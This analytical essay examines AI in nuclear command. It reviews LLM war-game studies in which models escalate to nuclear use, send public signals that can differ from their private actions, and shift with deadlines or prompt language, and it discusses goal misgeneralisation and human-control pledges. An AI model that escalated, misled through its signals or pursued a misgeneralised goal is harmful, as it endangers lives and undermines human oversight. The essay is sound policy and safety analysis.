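In the most detailed study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then issued a public signal and chose a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at once. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender through conventional war to all-out nuclear war, and the models received them as descriptions in words, without a numerical ranking. To represent accidents, the program had a small chance of replacing an action with a more escalatory one, and only the affected player knew.

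In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, and 76 per cent escalated to threats of a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland. The only game without tactical use was a forty-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the accident rule caused the other two cases, in one of which GPT-5.2 had chosen to issue a final warning.

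Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear escalations. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Few of Schneider and colleagues' human teams wanted to surrender territory either, so this pattern is less specific to machines than it might seem.

Deadlines sharply changed the models' behaviour. In the nine games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every time it faced a rival model, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games it played. In the twelve games with a fixed deadline, it used them every time it played and won three-quarters of its games against rivals. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Claude won every open-ended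 game against a rival but only a third of those with deadlines.

A deadline in Payne's games meant that a losing position would become final on a known turn. Unlike Andersen's shrinking decision window, it did not give a model less time to think. The results therefore concern the effect of believing that waiting means defeat. They don't show how a model or a person would perform with six minutes to examine a radar signal. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of other details in them.

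Other parts of the setup encouraged boldness. The models received profiles of their leaders, one of whom was described as "unpredictable", and some scenarios included a statement to a player that the opportunity might not come again. Claude cited that statement as a reason to press its advantage. Every game had a winner, so a stalemate that spared both countries did not count as a success.

### What the 95 per cent means

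AI Frontiers quotes a newspaper headline saying that AI models are more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, and calls it accurate. Payne's experiment cannot support that claim, because no humans played. Comparing his 95 per cent with the 9 per cent among Schneider's teams is also misleading. Her teams each made one set of choices in the second scenario, while Payne's games averaged about 31 choices between the two players. If every choice carried an independent 9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 95 per cent of games of that length would include nuclear use. Real choices in a crisis are not independent, so this calculation does not prove that the models were as restrained as people, but Payne's figure does not establish that they were less restrained.

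In a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight LLMs single multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios, about half of them on escalation. Varying the country and wording and asking each question five times produced about 380,000 answers. On escalation, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. Threats are the more plausible danger with an LLM adviser, because a threat looks moderate and, in Payne's games at least, usually drew escalation in return.

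The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked one of these questions once could not tell from the answer that asking again might reverse it. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual doctrines.

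*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows that a scenario can push results far in the other direction. Nine models advised a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt described a leadership that expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Under the rules, launching guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version, including versions where its side was already winning comfortably.

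The same model almost never chose to use nuclear weapons in the benchmark, used tactical ones in some of Payne's games and nearly always launched in Touchent's. Each result depends on the rules of the test as well as the model, so none shows the model's "real" tendency. A government that wanted to know how an AI adviser would behave would have to test the exact system and instructions it meant to use.

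Small changes in the instructions can affect a model's behaviour as much as the rules do. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Touchent then told the model which language to reason in. With the scenario in English, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Each condition had only thirty runs, and most of the other models showed no such effect. Users can also exploit this sensitivity to make models safer. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports promising early results from two simple measures that need little expertise, though it tested only one small model.

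Simulations do not always end in collapse. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that the most common outcomes among its models were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage, and that decisive victories were rare. By contrast, 86 per cent of Payne's games ended in a knockout.

A more basic objection to using any of these games to predict a war is that replacing human players with LLMs yields data about LLMs rather than people. Schneider and colleagues chose war-gaming because it lets researchers observe how people react to rare and dangerous events. Their players brought fears, professional habits and colleagues with them, and one who pushed for nuclear use reported being "overruled and impeached". Lamparth and colleagues found that simulated players hardly interacted in their discussions and that the models could not reproduce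 the effect of a player's background.

The objection is weaker if the question is how an AI adviser would behave, because then the model is the right thing to study. But these experiments mostly let the model decide, whereas in the danger Andersen describes, the model would influence a human who decides. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people and models working together, which would come much closer to that situation.

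### The panda, the keys and Dota 2

Andersen also supports his case with three machine-learning experiments unrelated to war. In the first, tiny changes to a picture made a neural network classify a panda as a gibbon. He dates this to 2018, but Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published the panda example in 2014. An image classifier converts the brightness of each pixel into a score for every possible label. The researchers calculated whether to brighten or darken each pixel to push the result towards error. Each adjustment was too small to see, but together they changed the label.

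Andersen goes straight from the adversarial panda picture to unfamiliar weather that might make a warning system "hallucinate" missiles. These are different kinds of failure, because someone has to design an adversarial picture. The sunlight that fooled the Soviet satellites in 1983 is a precedent for unfamiliar conditions, while the panda is a better precedent for sabotage, in which an enemy manipulates what a sensor or its software receives. An attacker would usually have more reason to hide a real launch than to fake one, and altering a rocket's heat as seen from orbit is much harder than editing a digital photograph. AI Frontiers argues that nobody will trust AI with nuclear decisions partly because it is hard to protect from such manipulation, so Andersen and his critic agree about the technology on this point.

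The second experiment involved Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for territory. Andersen writes that a "simple" AI from OpenAI beat human players at a modified version with strategies they had never considered, and that it would sacrifice its own fighters. The system was hardly simple. It learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself and adjusting its play towards whatever won. This method can produce surprising tactics, which supports his claim that an AI commander would be unpredictable. But it depends on a fast simulator and a clear winner, which war lacks. The sacrifices are also less sinister than they sound, because fighters in Dota 2 come back to life after a short wait.

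Of these experiments, the one in which an agent hoarded keys is the most relevant, at least to a machine that operates nuclear forces. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes where it earned a reward by opening chests with keys. Chests were plentiful and keys scarce, so collecting every key was always a good plan, and an agent that valued keys would earn the same reward as one that valued chests. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent went on collecting far more than it could use. It still navigated the maze well but pursued the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

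This has little bearing on software that only classifies heat signals, which does not pursue a goal over many steps. It may be relevant to software that gives advice in a crisis. GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's open-ended games was a poor guide to its behaviour under a deadline. Payne suspects that training on human ratings had made the model reluctant to escalate without ruling escalation out. He cannot test this from outside OpenAI, so the mechanism may differ from the one in the maze experiment. Langosco and colleagues could discover the hoarding by changing the maze, but engineers could test the command system that Andersen imagines in the same way only against crises they had thought to simulate.

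## What governments have promised about human control

Andersen asks governments to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Several have made the narrower promise that a person will stay in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep that promise and still let AI detect a launch, judge the enemy's intentions and draft the president's options. The pledges differ in how much of the process before a launch order they cover, and hardly any have legal force.

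### American policy and law

The Biden administration stated the American position in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, six months before the essay. Lin quotes its commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" means that the promise covers the information the president relies on as well as the launch order. But the review does not specify which actions are critical or what the human has to do. Lin finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early-warning data.

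He imagines a chain of command in which AI does everything from processing the satellite data to sending the national leader a confident recommendation. A human would technically be in the loop, but would have only the information the AI supplied. The American wording may rule out this extreme case, since it seems to require a person at some point before the president, but that person might only forward the AI's conclusion.

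A posture review is also only policy, so a later president can replace it without Congress's approval. In April 2023, six days before the essay appeared online, Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act to give the principle legal force. The bill would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or select targets for one, with an autonomous system that was not under "meaningful human control." It would not have restricted AI that only warns or advises. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

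Congress did include a policy statement in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024, though such a statement is much weaker than a ban on spending. The act made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". This covers less than the posture review, because it protects the human role in carrying out the president's decision but not in informing it.

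### Britain, France and China

Britain promised in its defence AI strategy of June 2022 that, whatever use it made of AI, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". Lin's automated chain would satisfy that wording, since a prime minister would still give the order. A month later Britain, France and the United States made a broader commitment in a joint paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use.

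China joined in on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account of the meeting added the words "instead of AI". Neither government treated the affirmation as a treaty, and it has no means of enforcement. According to the Brookings Institution's *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, five years of unofficial talks between American and Chinese specialists laid the groundwork. Brookings, a Washington think tank, convened the talks with Tsinghua University in Beijing, so it has an interest in presenting them as influential. Still, the affirmation suggests that rivals can agree on this principle without waiting for Andersen's "moment of relative peace".

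The agreement may have been possible because Biden and Xi gave up so little. Neither was known to be trying to hand the launch decision to a computer, and Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed doing so. He overlooks McGiffin and Lowther's 2019 article, but he is right that few people in government want to do it.

Biden and Xi's affirmation also leaves out the alerts and preparations that drive Klare's flash war. Brookings describes a similar danger during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983. NATO loaded dummy warheads onto aircraft, and the Soviet Union, which couldn't tell they were fake, readied nuclear forces with real ones. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, saw this and advised against responding in kind. A government could give Perroots's job to an AI without breaking the promise, because raising an alert is not a decision to use nuclear weapons.

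Conventional weapons create another gap. Brookings wants the ban to cover conventional strikes on nuclear forces, such as the air strikes on Soviet missiles in Cuba that most of President Kennedy's advisers recommended in 1962. Lin gives the example of an AI authorized to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the enemy also used those satellites for its nuclear forces, it might see the attack as a strategic threat, even though neither side had put AI into its nuclear command.

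### The General Assembly vote

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control* (2025), which is devoted to AI in nuclear command. The Assembly demanded that, until the world eliminates nuclear weapons, states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

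The resolution is not legally binding and accepts that AI will be part of NC3, so it falls well short of the ban Andersen proposes. But it goes further than the affirmation by Biden and Xi, because it covers the whole command system rather than just the decision to use the weapons.

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution.

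RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly did. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the text left out risks outside NC3 and differences in how nuclear states run their systems and what they disclose.

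The Western objection is accurate, since the only opportunities the resolution mentions are for using AI to verify disarmament and make it more transparent. Still, this is a weak reason to vote against a demand so close to what the three governments had already promised. The resolution even quotes the British and French commitment. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. That seems plausible, because a government can reinterpret its own policy, but other states can use a UN demand to judge whether it has complied.

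Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States opposed a general resolution on military AI as well as the nuclear one, although it had supported a similar general resolution in 2024. The American delegation warned of "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. Britain and France were not among the five states that voted against the general resolution, so they seem to have objected specifically to the nuclear text.

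The two sides may disagree less about the technology than the vote suggests. Braulio Fausto, a diplomat from Mexico, which sponsored the nuclear resolution, acknowledged in November 2026 that AI might identify threats more accurately and improve a government's picture of events. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that he worried the speed of AI would leave less time to deliberate and defuse a crisis.

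ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, calls the resolution a cautious move towards risk reduction, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The resolution did give the subject a regular place in UN diplomacy, since the Assembly put it on the agenda for its 2026 session. States also discussed military AI in Geneva in 2026. Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that most of that discussion concerned conventional war, but that many participants insisted humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

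### The treaty conferences of 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Its members met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 to review it. An early draft of their final document referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that the idea had unusually broad support, including from Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and it was dropped from the text.

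The last draft also omitted measures to deal with the "entanglement" of conventional and nuclear forces, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It kept only a reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

Even that was not adopted, because the conference ended without an agreed document, as the previous two had. AI was not the main obstacle. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran can never seek nuclear weapons, which Iran refused to accept. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, saw no consensus and did not put the draft to a decision.

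Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use as a bargaining chip, but the evidence for a shared plan is weak. They name only Russia as objecting, and the United States, Britain and France had offered a fuller commitment at the treaty's previous conference. Still, those three do not seem to have pushed for the language. The American delegate said he had been ready to accept the final draft without it, and Flatoff and Kimball found that all five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament.

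On 4 December 2026 the parties to a different agreement, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the 75 parties warned about AI in early-warning systems as well as in command and control. Their call is more explicit than the American and British pledges, but it places no new limits on the parties themselves, because they have already renounced nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

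### Verification and the end of New START

New START, the last of the arms-reduction treaties that Andersen takes as his model, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian strategic weapons without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. Russia offered to respect the old limits for another year, and at the review conference Russia and China urged the United States to consider the offer. The United States wanted talks that included China, but China said it was not interested. Andersen's proposed ban therefore has no successor treaty to build on, and no current negotiations could easily take it up.

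Those treaties were not a close fit for AI. They limited objects such as missiles and submarines, and Lin points out that satellites could watch a country build a submarine or a silo, or test a missile. AI development happens indoors and is mostly civilian. Even on-site inspectors could not tell what a computer was doing without seeing its code, and a determined state could disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". He also expects governments to be reluctant to give up software that might be useful.

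Andersen shares the doubt about inspection but still wants the treaty. His position is easier to defend for a ban on automated launch than for a ban on all AI in NC3. Lin is mainly concerned with AI that would help a country destroy its enemy's forces in a first strike, for example by finding submarines. A state could gain a real advantage by promising not to develop such AI and then secretly doing so. A state that secretly automates its launch decision risks starting a nuclear war by mistake and being destroyed in the retaliation, so it has a reason to keep a human in charge whether or not its rival does.

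A secret dead hand also deters nobody, which should make cheating even less attractive. This logic has limits, since the Soviet Union built its own dead hand, Perimeter, without announcing it. Leaders may want such a system to reassure themselves, or because they fear that the enemy already has one. Inspections would ease that fear if anyone could devise them, but a promise that serves each side's own safety can last without inspections better than most promises can.

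### Making human control operational

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. A government can begin that work on its own, without waiting for a rival to sign anything. Lin offers a way to decide which uses of AI are tolerable. He considers a use less risky if it meets one or more of these conditions:

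- a mistake would do little harm;
- companies are already pursuing something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- they can check it against clear facts;
- the rest of the system works without it;
- someone can limit the damage if it fails.

Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out does well by these standards, but software used to advise a president on an enemy's intentions does badly because the stakes are extremely high, time is short and nobody can check an intention against the facts. Early warning falls in between because engineers can test a detector against recorded launches, but officers would have only minutes to question its output in a crisis. Lin gives no formula for weighing the conditions, so officials could still disagree about such cases. But unlike the phrase "in the loop", his list would let them reject dangerous advisory software even when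 a human keeps the formal authority to launch.

He also thinks that the risk of AI depends on the nuclear forces it is used with. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable to a first strike, which gives a president a reason to launch them on warning, before the enemy's warheads land. A country without such missiles would have less to fear from a false alarm, whether it came from a person or a machine. Lin takes no position on whether the United States should scrap its silos. Doing so would ease the time pressure on which Andersen bases his argument, and it would be far easier to verify, by satellite, than a limit on software.

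Some uses of AI could strengthen human control. The Pentagon continuously checks whether people who work with nuclear weapons remain reliable, looking for problems such as debt, drug use and misconduct. Lin suggests that AI could search this information and flag cases for a person to review, or recognise authorised staff by the way they walk.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out "fail-safe reviews", which are regular, independent examinations of how nuclear systems might allow accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. It argues that earlier reviews could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test it adequately, but that both assumptions may fail for AI. It also sees a shortage of qualified people, because the builders of advanced models generally do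 not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

A thorough review could show which of the assessments that reach a president had passed through a language model. Shanahan fears that leaders may not know this. The review would reassure other countries less, since a government would probably keep most of the findings secret. Published doctrine, which the General Assembly urged, could help reassure them, although a rival would have to take it on trust. To be informative, the doctrine would have to specify practical details, such as whether an officer must check the sensor data before a warning goes to the president, and whether software may raise an alert level by itself. The American, British, French and Chinese statements that Lin quotes cover neither point.
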